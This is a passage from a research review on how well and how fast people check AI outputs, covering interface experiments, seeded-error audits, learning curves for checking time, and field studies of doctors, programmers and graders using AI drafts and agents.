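Although explanations saved 20 seconds, Irons and colleagues found that the explanation group was significantly worse at spotting wrong answers. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but 70 percent of the answers were right, so a person could score well by accepting nearly everything. If exactly 30 percent of the answers in each group were wrong, the figures in the table imply that people caught about 74 percent of the wrong answers with the full article, 81 percent with passages and only 41 percent with explanations.

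People also rejected more correct answers when they had passages, about 16 percent by the same calculation, compared with 9 percent with the full article. In Woods's terms, the passage group had a stricter response criterion, but was not necessarily better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Still, for someone who mainly wants to catch errors, passages were faster than the full article and about as good.

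The explanations may have done unusually badly because the researchers asked the AI to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. It sometimes refused and explained why the answer was wrong. An AI that honestly looked for errors could help more. But the explanations also raised people's trust in the system that produced the answers from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and too much trust could lead people to spend less time checking.

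### Agent traces, checkpoints and interactive solutions

Agents are harder to check because they take many steps, which they usually record in a long log called a trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display to make traces easier to use. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the evidence in the trace. Twelve employees of a technology company judged the agent's answers to research questions, half of them with the new display and half with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

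Participants took 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. With the new display, participants were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, rating their confidence 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

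Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The new display could add to that impression, since it put a green tick beside any requirement the agent marked as met, correctly or not. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with school mathematics. In the study, 125 students checked AI-written solutions, presented either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. The best format was a diagram that students could step through, with each number in the same colour wherever it appeared. Students judged 85.6 percent of solutions correctly with the diagram and 73.5 percent with plain text. They were also faster with the diagram, averaging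 57.9 seconds instead of 64.7, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Nine of every ten solutions contained a seeded error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90 percent, higher than any group's score. But the students also had to say where the error was. They found the faulty step 85.2 percent of the time with the diagram and 66.1 percent with text, which suggests that the diagram helped them see errors. We can learn little from this experiment about how they would do if errors were rare.

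Another way to save time is to check an agent's work before it finishes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing when an agent should pause and ask for confirmation. It uses the chance that each step is right and the time people need to confirm steps and to find and correct errors. In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, these checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent, compared with checking only at the end. Each confirmation took 38 percent less time because people had fewer steps to consider.

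But people had to confirm more often and spent more time confirming overall. The agent's work on the task took up about 78 percent of the total time, and much of the saving came from having fewer steps to redo after an error. Checkpoints cut the total time by about 29 percent when the error came early, hardly changed it when the error came in the middle, and added 4.5 percent when it came late. The paper doesn't report how many errors people missed, which matters because the method treats all earlier steps as correct once a person confirms the current one, making a missed error harder to find later.

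The results of these experiments fall into four groups.

| Result | Checking aid |
|---|---|
| Faster and about as accurate | Retrieved passages; redesigned agent traces |
| Faster but less accurate at catching errors | AI explanations that argue for the answer |
| More accurate, perhaps also faster | Interactive diagrams of a solution |
| Less total time, accuracy unknown | Checkpoints during an agent's task |

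The passages and diagrams helped people find the evidence, while the explanations gave them a verdict. Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation, which found that people lose more of their ability to notice errors when a machine recommends a decision than when it only gathers information. The agent traces did some of both, which may be why they saved time without improving error detection. However, these experiments used different tasks and participants, and none compared evidence and verdicts across several kinds of work.

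### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In these interface experiments, between 30 and 90 percent of outputs were wrong, except in the agent tasks with checkpoints, where nearly every run contained an error. An AI system good enough for regular use would normally make far fewer mistakes, and people would probably catch a smaller share of them, as with the airport screeners who miss unusual threats. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have also found it when people read medical images.

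*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51 percent of those images on average. Miss rates fell as cancerous cells became more common, while false alarms rose. The students knew the proportion in advance, so they weren't simply mistaken about how rare the cells were.

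One reason is that people change their response criterion. If nearly every output is sound, most things that look slightly odd will turn out to be harmless, so people want more evidence before they object. They may also stop looking sooner. The worker in the search model does this too, and it is sensible for her because a long search will usually find nothing. Stopping sooner becomes a problem when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm and people still treat the two as about equally bad.

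Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. When Epping and colleagues combined the students' judgements by majority vote, the miss rate for the rarest cells went up. If each reviewer misses a faulty item more than half the time, the majority will usually miss it too. Flagging an item whenever at least one reviewer objects catches more faults, though it also raises more false alarms. Three independent reviewers who each miss 51 percent of faults would all miss the same fault only 13 percent of the time. In practice the figure would be somewhat higher, since people who all expect faults to be rare tend to miss the same ones.

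Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a platform where people label medical images. Workers saw a stream of images in which 20 percent of the cells were cancerous, mixed with practice images on which they got feedback. They missed fewer cancerous cells in the main stream when 50 percent of the practice images showed cancerous cells, rather than 20 percent. A hospital could try something similar by mixing known faulty summaries into the ones its doctors check and telling them afterwards which they had missed, though the doctors would probably also raise more false alarms. The experiment used cell images, so we don't know whether this works for AI-written text.

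### Measuring detection with seeded errors

An organisation can't calculate its detection rate from the faults its staff report, because it doesn't know how many they missed. It can estimate the rate by planting faults, called seeded errors, in a random sample of outputs, mixing these with the others, and counting how many seeded errors the checkers catch. It also needs to count how often checkers reject sound outputs, or it might mistake general suspicion for skill. It must remove any seeded errors the checkers missed before anyone uses the outputs.

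*EduPanel* (2026) applied this method to an AI system that evaluates teaching videos. Experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs. They caught 51 percent of the false positives, where the AI had reported something that wasn't there, and 40 percent of the false negatives, where it had overlooked something. O'Kane and colleagues similarly found that omissions from clinical notes may be harder to spot than inventions.

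The result depends on which errors the researchers plant. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89 percent of the errors in which a figure belonged to another company in the same brief, because the number then appeared twice. For other kinds of error, it caught between 44 and 67 percent. An organisation should therefore plant errors like those its AI system has made, in about the same proportions, and only a few at a time. If 2 percent of outputs contain errors and the organisation plants errors in another 10 percent, checkers will face six times as many faulty outputs as usual and may become more alert.

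### Blind audits

A blind audit looks for real errors that escaped checking. An independent expert examines a random sample of finished work without knowing who checked it, how long they took or whether AI was involved. Auditing work done with and without AI shows how many extra errors escape when AI is used, which is needed to calculate the break-even error cost.

To find the detection rate, the auditor also has to examine a sample of drafts before anyone checks them. If 10 percent of the drafts and 2 percent of the finished outputs are faulty, the checkers caught 80 percent of the faulty drafts, assuming they introduced no new errors. The auditor would get the same result even after missing half of all faults, because the measured rates would be 5 and 1 percent. But faults that survive a check are probably subtler than average, and if the auditor misses a larger share of those, the estimated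 detection rate will be too high.

The closest measure to such an audit in METR's 2025 trial is the time developers spent fixing their code after a colleague reviewed it. Lijo found that this averaged 14.9 minutes for tasks where AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. The measure also covers only problems the reviewer noticed, and some requested changes concern style rather than faults.

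Measuring the detection rate precisely also takes many seeded errors. With 25 seeded errors and a true detection rate of 44 percent, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, and with 100 it is still about 10. To reliably detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent, an organisation would need roughly 200 seeded errors before the change and 200 after it. Such a fall would double the number of missed errors, while the timesheets might show only that checking had become faster.

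## What a learning curve for checking would look like

People usually get faster at a task as they repeat it, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. A learning curve for checking relates the number of outputs a person has checked to the time the next one takes. The best-known formula for such curves is the power law of practice. With a floor, which is the time that remains however much a person practises, it is

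time on the nth output = floor + (first time − floor) × n^(−b),

where a larger b means faster learning.

Suppose a doctor takes 180 seconds to check her first AI summary, her floor is 60 seconds and b is 0.5. She starts 120 seconds above the floor, and this excess halves whenever the number of summaries she has checked quadruples. She takes 120 seconds on the 4th summary, 90 on the 16th and 75 on the 64th. She has to reach her 256th to save another 7.5 seconds.

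In a chapter of Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981), Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that this law holds for practice of all kinds. They dated it to a 1926 study in which people traced mazes in a mirror. In the law's simplest version, which sets no minimum time, a plot of the logarithm of time against the logarithm of the trial number is roughly a straight line.

Leaving out the floor makes little difference early on but a large difference later. A curve without a floor that also starts at 180 seconds and reaches 120 on the 4th summary gives 80 seconds on the 16th, only 10 fewer than with the floor. On the 1,000th summary, it gives 24 seconds instead of 64. A hospital that plans its staffing from the first few weeks of data could badly underestimate how long checking will take later.

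Newell and Rosenbloom also warned that people can trade accuracy for speed, so a speed curve is undefined unless accuracy is specified. They focused on times at roughly constant quality. For checking, accuracy means the detection rate.

### Averages and individuals

Newell and Rosenbloom averaged each of their data sets across people. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote and colleagues fitted curves to each person separately in 17 data sets, and an exponential curve fit most people better than a power curve. Each repetition removes the same proportion of the remaining time above the floor on an exponential curve, but a shrinking proportion on a power curve. The table compares the doctor's power curve with an exponential curve that has the same floor and the same times on the 1st and 4th summaries.

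| Summary | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 180 s | 180 s |
| 4th | 120 s | 120 s |
| 16th | 90 s | 64 s |
| 64th | 75 s | 60 s |

*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) explains how averaging can produce a power law that no individual follows. Everyone contributes to the early improvement, but only the slow learners are still improving later. For example, two doctors might both start 120 seconds above the floor. One halves her excess with every summary, and the other halves his every 16 summaries. Their average excess halves after 3 summaries but takes 13 more to halve again. The average makes learning appear to slow down, although each doctor learns at a constant rate.

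Evans and colleagues reanalysed the same 17 data sets and added another. A third shape, a delayed exponential, fit most of the tasks best. In this shape, people improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The quick phase can come when someone discovers a better strategy. *Power Steps to Perfection*, a Psychonomic Society account of research by Donner and Hardy, reports that some people's curves include one or more sudden steps.

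Checking time probably also falls in steps. A doctor might check half a minute faster from one day to the next because she has found the links from each statement to its source, or because she has stopped reading the medication list. An average over forty doctors would smooth both kinds of step into a gradual decline and hide the difference between them.

### Trainees reading prostate scans

*Prostate MRI learning curves* (Stegarescu, Burian and colleagues, 2025) measured both time and accuracy as trainees learned to read scans without AI. Ten radiology trainees and four urology trainees, none of whom had read this kind of scan before, read 200 prostate scans. A platform timed each reading and then told the trainee whether the answers were right. The table shows how much time the trainees saved per scan over each block of 50, and the change in their agreement with experts on whether a scan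 showed a suspicious lesion and where.

| Scans | Radiology: time saved | Radiology: agreement | Urology: time saved | Urology: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 101 s | +24 points | 168 s | +30 points |
| 51–100 | 22 s | +4 | 26 s | −1 |
| 101–150 | 12 s | −4 | −4 s | −7 |
| 151–200 | 37 s | 0 | 26 s | +9 |

Radiology trainees achieved 58 percent of their total time saving in the first 50 scans, and urology trainees achieved 78 percent of theirs. The urology group's later changes in time were not statistically significant.

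The trainees' reading time stopped falling steeply after about 40 scans, though that estimate is imprecise. Their agreement with the experts kept improving until about 70 to 75 scans, so a supervisor who judged them by speed alone might have ended their training too early.

The results from the last 50 scans are harder to interpret. The radiology trainees became 37 seconds faster but didn't agree more often with the experts about lesions. They may have become more efficient at the same accuracy, or the last scans may have been easier. All the trainees read the scans in the same order, and both groups improved by about 19 percentage points at grading image quality in this last block. Both had also done worse on lesions in the previous block. The scans themselves could have caused these shared changes. Stegarescu and colleagues acknowledge that differences between cases may have affected the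 shape of the curves, even though they balanced the scans in sets of ten.

The researchers fitted flexible curves to each group, so the study doesn't show whether any individual followed a power law. Trainees also got immediate feedback on every case, which people who check AI outputs rarely get. A doctor who misses a fault in a summary may never hear about it, so she could become faster without becoming more accurate.

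### What a user becomes familiar with

A doctor who has checked 200 AI summaries has learned several things at once. She knows the screen, including where the sources are and how to open them. She may know more about the medical subject and about particular patients. She may also have learned which mistakes the AI tends to make.

After a change of model, everything a checker knows about the subject and the patients should still apply. Their knowledge of the screen should also apply if the new model runs in the same program. Their knowledge of the AI's mistakes is the most likely to become outdated.

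These kinds of knowledge may save very different amounts of time. Clark, Huckman and Staats (2013), in *Learning from Customers*, analysed 2.7 million cases read by 97 radiologists at a company that interprets scans for hospitals. The company assigned cases at random among the on-duty radiologists qualified to read them, so the faster ones did not get easier work. Reading another 1,000 cases of the same body part from the same hospital cut a radiologist's time per case by 13.8 seconds, or about 7 percent. Another 1,000 cases of the same body part from other hospitals saved only about 1 second, and 1,000 unrelated cases saved 0.6 seconds.

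This comparison probably exaggerates the value of knowing the hospital. On average, a radiologist had read only 44 earlier cases of the same body part from the same hospital, but nearly 7,600 from other hospitals. By then she had probably learned most of what she could from those other cases. At the measured rate, 44 cases would save less than a second. Clark and colleagues also couldn't examine whether faster readings were as accurate, because the company recorded discrepancies in only 0.3 percent of cases. Still, researchers can split experience into kinds and estimate the effect of each separately, as this study did. Studies of checking could do the same by recording whether the doctor has seen the patient before.

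Some of what people learn about one AI's mistakes may still apply to its successor, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

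However, these figures cover only questions that more than one model got wrong, so they don't show how often a new model fails where the old one succeeded. Those failures would surprise an experienced user. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI system's predictions for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is right 98 percent of the time instead of 95, but the new system makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may accept wrong predictions that she would have questioned from an unfamiliar system.

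In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective. An AI assistant that was right 80 percent of the time recommended an answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where the assistant failed, for example on blue squares.

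After 75 of the 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85 percent. Workers earned more than they would have without the update if it introduced no new kinds of error, but otherwise they earned less than with the old, less accurate assistant, because they had to learn again when it failed. The game was designed to isolate this effect by giving workers no way to get better at judging the objects themselves. In a hospital, a doctor's medical knowledge would partly protect her.

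### Why checking time can fall

Checking times can fall over the months for reasons other than greater skill, over-trust or a better model. The later cases may be easier, or slow users may stop using the system, which lowers a department's average.

In the earlier example from Lijo's search model, with k at 5 minutes and an error rate of 10 percent, the best checking time was 12.3 minutes. In every row of the table, the average falls from 12.3 to 5.4 minutes, so timing alone isn't enough to tell the causes apart.

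| Why the time fell | True error rate | Detection rate | Outputs with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improves, or the AI errs less on easier cases | 2.5% | 66% | 0.85% |
| Users find faults faster (k falls to about 1.5 minutes) | 10% | 98% | 0.25% |
| Users wrongly believe the error rate is 2.5% | 10% | 66% | 3.4% |
| The slower half of users leave | 10% | 66% | 3.4% |

In the last row, half the users believe the error rate is 2.5 percent and check for 5.4 minutes. The other half believe it is 40 percent and check for 19.3 minutes. The average is 12.3 minutes. When the slower half stop using the AI, the average falls to 5.4 minutes, although nobody has changed how they check. Escaped errors rise from 1.8 to 3.4 percent of outputs because the more careful people have left.

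Experience can correct over-trust, but only while the user still checks. A user who believes the error rate is 2.5 percent and checks for 5.4 minutes would expect to find faults in about 1.7 percent of outputs. If the true rate is 10 percent, she will find faults in 6.6 percent, and after a hundred outputs she should start to suspect that the AI is worse than she thought. If she believes the rate is below 0.85 percent, under the model she should stop checking. She then finds no faults, which seems to confirm her belief.

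People can also get better at checking with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the accuracy of fact-checkers working without AI help rose from 75.1 percent in the first wave of experiments to 82.7 percent in the third, which drew on the same pool of people. By then, the evidence display that had worked best in earlier experiments gave them no significant further benefit. Practice is the most likely explanation for the rise, but some of it could have come from weaker fact-checkers being less likely to return. A trial's result may also depend on when it is run, because a tool that helps beginners may show no benefit six months later.

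### A study that could separate the causes

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors get better at checking AI discharge summaries. It could recruit 80 doctors, have each check 200 summaries, and time every check.

The hospital should keep the AI system the same throughout the study, including the model version, its instructions and the screen. It should also assign the summaries at random, so that a doctor's later ones are no easier than her first. Every month, an auditor should examine a sample of unchecked summaries to see whether the error rate has changed. If it hasn't, a better model or easier cases can't explain much of a fall in checking time.

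Seeded errors should appear at a constant rate throughout. If researchers plant one in 5 percent of the summaries, the doctors together will see about 200 errors across each doctor's first 50 summaries and another 200 across the last 50. That is roughly enough to detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent in the share of errors they catch, although differences between doctors would make the estimate less precise. To measure over-trust directly, the researchers could ask each doctor after every 25 summaries how many of the next 100 she expects to be faulty.

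Staggered start dates help separate familiarity from other changes in a hospital. The researchers could randomly divide the doctors into four groups of 20 that start a month apart. If checking gets faster around the 50th summary in every group, familiarity is the likely cause. If all four groups get faster in the same week of March, something else has happened, such as a change in staffing or an unannounced software update. *Habituation at the Gate* similarly used statistics to separate reviewers' experience from calendar time.

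Each doctor should have her own curve. Two hundred recorded times are enough to show whether she improved smoothly or in steps, and roughly where her times level off. Ten seeded errors are too few to estimate her detection rate, so the researchers would have to combine data across doctors. For this kind of problem, Evans and colleagues recommend hierarchical models, which fit each person separately but use the other people's data to make each estimate more stable. The researchers should also keep the early times of doctors who drop out and compare them with the early times of those who stay.

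After the 200th summary, every doctor could stop using the system for four weeks. Stegarescu and colleagues did not test whether their trainees kept their skills, which a hospital whose staff rotate between wards would need to know. After the break, half the doctors, chosen at random, would return to the old model and half would use a new one on the same screen, and each would check 50 more summaries. The old-model group's results would show the effect of the break, and the difference between the groups would show the effect of changing the model. With about 100 seeded errors in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference in the share of errors caught, such as 90 percent against 75.

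The researchers should plant typical mistakes from both the old model and the new one in both halves of the study. If doctors with the new model slow down at first but catch both kinds of mistake, they have noticed the change and are learning the new model's weaknesses. If they stay as fast as before and miss more of the new model's mistakes than the other doctors do, they are trusting a model they don't yet know because they trusted the old one.

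## Whether checking time has fallen with familiarity

An 80-doctor trial with deliberately planted errors would be larger and stricter than the studies that have followed AI users over time. Most of those studies timed whole tasks, and they provide little evidence on whether people caught the AI's mistakes. In the study that came closest to timing checking alone, the time people took did not fall over six weeks.

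### Patient messages

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) analysed 10,679 replies to patients by 122 primary care physicians at UC San Diego Health in the summer of 2023. Fifty-two of the physicians had volunteered to receive AI-drafted replies. Of these, 25 chosen at random got the drafts at once, and the other 27 got them three weeks later. The 70 physicians who hadn't volunteered never got drafts.

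As in the Dutch study of patient messages, reading time ended when the physician started her reply, so it includes time spent reading the patient's message. The table gives the median in seconds, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets.

| Group | Three weeks before | First three weeks | Next three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts at once | 26 (11–69) | 31 (15–70), with drafts | 31 (14–70), with drafts |
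| Drafts after three weeks | 25 (10–67) | 29 (11–77), no drafts yet | 32 (15–72), with drafts |
| Never | 21 (9–54) | 22 (9–63) | 23 (9–60) |

The first group's median rose from 26 to 31 seconds when the drafts arrived and was still 31 in the next period. Physicians probably do some checking after they start a reply, but that part didn't get faster with use either. The median time from starting a reply to sending it rose from 60 seconds in the first three weeks to 65 in the next three.

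The study could easily have missed a small improvement. Each physician in that group sent only about 31 replies per period, and only four kinds of message qualified for a draft. Judging by how widely the times varied, the margin of error on a change in the median is at least four seconds either way. The drafts had added only about five seconds, so physicians could have halved that extra time without the data showing it.

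The second group's times are harder to explain. The median rose from 25 to 29 seconds while the physicians were waiting for the drafts, then only from 29 to 32 when the drafts arrived. Tai-Seale and colleagues don't discuss the early rise. It may be chance, or the physicians may have changed how they worked because they knew they would soon get the tool, which the researchers mention as a general risk in studies with waiting lists. Patients may also have sent messages that took longer to read in those weeks.

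The quartiles give some support to the last explanation. In the first three weeks, the upper quartile rose by ten seconds in the waiting group and by nine in the group that never got drafts, so long readings got longer even for physicians without drafts. The lower quartile rose by about four seconds in each volunteer group when that group got its drafts, and barely moved at any other time. The drafts therefore probably slowed the quickest readings, but other causes may account for part of the rise in the medians. If the researchers had studied only the first group, they would have attributed the whole five seconds to the drafts.

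Tai-Seale and colleagues estimate that drafts increased reading time by 21.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.2 to 41.0 percent), combining all three groups and counting the waiting period as time without drafts. They didn't measure whether physicians caught the errors in the drafts. One physician who strongly recommended the tool still worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload".

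Physicians' own impressions over a shorter period show no trend either. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), physicians kept a diary for five days and rated how much time an AI assistant saved them. The ratings didn't change significantly among the ten who filled in all five days, though a study this small and short could detect only a large change.

### Programmers and coding agents

In METR's 2025 trial, AI made programming tasks take 19 percent longer. Becker and colleagues tested whether this slowdown shrank as developers gained experience with the Cursor editor. AI slowed the 44 percent of developers who had used Cursor before about as much as it slowed the newcomers. The slowdown also stayed about the same when the researchers excluded each developer's first few AI tasks, up to the first eight. Over the first 50 hours of Cursor use, including use before the trial, more experience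 didn't clearly reduce the slowdown.

AI seemed to make work about 25 percent faster for those with more than 50 hours of Cursor use, but that estimate came from a single developer. After the paper appeared online, a second developer corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours of Cursor use before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks brings the estimated speedup to roughly zero.

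These tests are weaker than they look because the developers did an average of 8.5 AI tasks each, so leaving out the first eight removes most of the data. The trial also timed whole tasks. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent of the time on AI tasks, so if practice had halved that share, total time would have fallen by less than 5 percent, far too little for the trial to detect.

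Comparing work with and without AI can also overstate how much faster people get with practice. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at working without it. The AI would then seem to save more time even if they were no faster with it than before. Recording checking time for each output avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how fast people work unaided.

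The ten developers who returned for METR's second experiment appeared to do better with AI, but they had better tools as well as more experience, so we can't tell how much familiarity helped.

Anthropic has data on many more users of its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without approving its individual steps in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's analysis, reports that people with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 percent.

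Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy. New users tend to approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That could take more or less of their time, depending on how closely they watch between interruptions, which the logs don't show. The product also improved over the period, and experienced users may have been giving it different tasks. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it before they could count as experienced.

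A high approval rate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests, and suggests that many of them click without reading. Many may well do so, but Anthropic was promoting a feature that replaces these requests, and a careful user would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent of the commands were safe. Planting a few unsafe commands in a test environment would help tell careful users from careless ones. Comparing how users respond to their first hundred requests with how they respond around their thousandth would show whether they become more careless over time.

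### Reports of faster decisions

The clearest fall in checking time over several months comes from a study of cancer care in Ukraine, *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline-based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* (Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, 2026). A tumour board is a group of specialists who meet to agree on a patient's diagnosis and treatment. The study mainly compared such boards with an AI system that reads treatment guidelines and patient data and proposes a plan. It also followed 37 surgeons, gynaecologists and family doctors from general and rural hospitals, who used the system to plan treatment without a board.

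Before they had the AI, all 37 doctors said they needed more than 30 minutes to decide on a plan. With the AI, 6 of 37 said they needed no more than 30 minutes at the start of the study, 14 of 35 after three months, and 23 of 34 after six months. Dropouts can't explain much of the change, because even if the three doctors who left had all still needed more than 30 minutes, the share at six months would be 62 percent (23 of 37).

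Other explanations are harder to rule out. The study had no comparison group of doctors planning treatment without AI over the same six months, so the doctors may have just become better at planning cancer treatment. They reported their times in broad bands on a questionnaire, so a doctor who went from 31 minutes to 29 would move into a faster band. The system may also have changed. The paper names the model as GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI released in November 2025, but the researchers collected the boards' reports between January 2023 and October 2025. At least some of the work must therefore have involved an earlier model.

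The doctors' opinions don't match their reported times very well. The share who agreed that AI reduced their decision time fell from 22 of 35 at three months to 20 of 34 at six, even though the share who found the system easy to use rose from 24 of 35 to 33 of 34. The drop is too small to mean much, but there is no sign in these answers that the doctors credited the AI with their growing speed.

The times also cover the whole decision, not just checking the AI's proposal. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan tracked how often the boards' diagnoses and treatment plans later had to change, but they give no such figures for these 37 doctors. The doctors may have got faster because they had begun to accept the AI's plans with less thought.

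An older experiment shows how quickly people can learn a new screen. In *Design Principles Developed through User-Centered and Socio-Technical Methods Improve Clinician Satisfaction* (2020), clinicians worked through simulated cases with alerts about how a patient's genes affect their response to a drug. The table shows the average time per case for clinicians who started with the original alert design and for those who started with a new one.

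| Cases | Original design first | New design first |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 1 min 58 s | 41 s |
| Second four | 1 min 4 s | 50 s |
| Third four | 49 s | 30 s |

Clinicians who started with the original design took less than half as long per case by the end as they did at the start. The researchers conclude that the original design had a steep learning curve, mostly within the first four cases. Some of the later fall could come from these clinicians' switch to the new design. Those who started with the new design needed only 41 seconds per case from the beginning, so the original screen, rather than the medical problem, probably caused most of the initial delay.

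If a doctor's checking time drops sharply over her first few AI summaries, she may only have learned how to use the screen. In that case, a better screen design would have saved her that time from the first day.

### When users improve the output

In some studies, people got faster partly because the AI's output had changed to suit them. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system for writing delicate emails, such as turning down a request from a relative. Sixteen people each wrote three related emails with it in a single session. They spent an average of 7 minutes 30 seconds revising the first draft and 4 minutes 37 seconds revising each of the later ones, 38 percent less.

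PersonaMail stores the edits a person makes, along with the reasons for them, and offers to apply similar edits to later drafts with one click. People made about a third of their later revisions this way. They could also reuse the settings from an earlier email, so the later drafts probably needed fewer changes. Yao and colleagues credit both the users' growing familiarity and the stored edits, but can't say how much each contributed. To find out, they could have cleared the system's memory between emails for half the participants.

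The revision times also combine checking with repair, and one-click edits mainly save repair time. Participants rated all three emails about equally highly, but nobody else judged whether the emails were fit to send. One participant said that by the third email they "increasingly trusted that the system could give more accurate output". Checking the drafts less was reasonable if they had improved, but otherwise it was over-trust, which the participants' own ratings might not reveal.

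Users can also improve an AI system's output by rewriting their instructions. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Patterson, Kovacs and Lees, 2025) describes a pilot in which two resident physicians in Halifax, Canada, tried an AI scribe on home visits to palliative care patients. After every visit, the resident adjusted the scribe's instructions for writing the note. Each resident gave up on their first note because it would have taken more than an hour to edit. The residents edited all 17 of the later notes that the researchers timed.

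The study wasn't designed to measure a learning curve. It compared the scribe with dictation and found that the scribe was faster for one resident and made no significant difference for the other. It doesn't report whether editing time fell from note to note, and the comparison leaves out the two abandoned notes, where any learning curve would have been steepest. The residents also dictated a note for the same visit, so whichever note they did second may have been quicker.

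The resident who saved time also gave the scribe's drafts steadily higher grades for organisation and usefulness. Usefulness rose by an average of 0.22 points per note on a five-point scale, or about two points over eleven notes. But accuracy didn't improve significantly for either resident. Better instructions may therefore save time rearranging a note without reducing the need to check its facts.

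Patterson and colleagues cite earlier research in which the heaviest users of AI scribes saved the most time per note. This could be because they had more practice, or because doctors who benefit from a scribe have more reason to use it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same doctors from their first note.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that people who have used its Claude models for longer are more likely to get successful responses. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) reports that people with at least six months' experience have a 10 percent higher success rate. Their choice of tasks, country and model doesn't explain the difference. But people who got poor results early on may have stopped using Claude, so the experienced group could consist of those who were always better at using it.

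If experience improves the results, it could shorten checking indirectly. Someone who gives better instructions gets fewer faulty outputs, and in Lijo's search model a lower error rate justifies a shorter check. GDPval predicts that with practice professionals will both improve their instructions and review faster. The Anthropic data is relevant only to the first prediction, because it measures success and not reading time.

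### When people stop using the drafts

People who find checking tedious may stop reading what the AI writes. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026), eleven teaching assistants graded four homework assignments in a university machine learning course. After grading each answer, they could choose to write the student feedback. For a random half of the answers, an AI system showed them a draft they could use, edit or ignore.

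The software recorded the time between the end of grading and the start of a short survey about the answer. The averages below include answers that got no feedback.

| Homework | Time with a draft | Time without a draft | Drafts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 s | 8.6 s | 30% |
| 2 | 8.6 s | 2.9 s | 20% |
| 3 | 27.0 s | 2.5 s | 15% |
| 4 | 7.7 s | 2.0 s | 7% |

Between the first homework and the last, the assistants seem to have become almost twice as fast on answers with a draft, but they also became faster on answers without one. Answers with a draft took between 5.6 and 5.8 seconds longer than answers without one on the first, second and fourth assignments. The difference was much larger on the third, but that average is very imprecise and probably reflects a few long gaps, such as an assistant taking a break.

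Random assignment means that fatigue, deadlines and easier questions would have affected answers with and without a draft alike, so they can't easily explain why the extra time stayed the same. The assistants apparently didn't get faster at dealing with drafts. But the extra time includes writing feedback as well as reading the draft, and the questions differed from one assignment to the next.

The last column is the share of all drafts shown that the assistants used, calculated from how often they gave feedback and how often that feedback drew on the draft. Among the answers that got feedback, the share whose feedback drew on a draft rose from 60 percent on the first homework to 78 percent on the second, then fell to 34 percent by the fourth. The assistants also rated the drafts as less useful over time.

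In interviews, one assistant said that proofreading the drafts made the work take longer. Another stopped reading them towards the end of the semester, when there was too much else to do. Skipping checks lowers the average checking time even if no one has learned to check faster.

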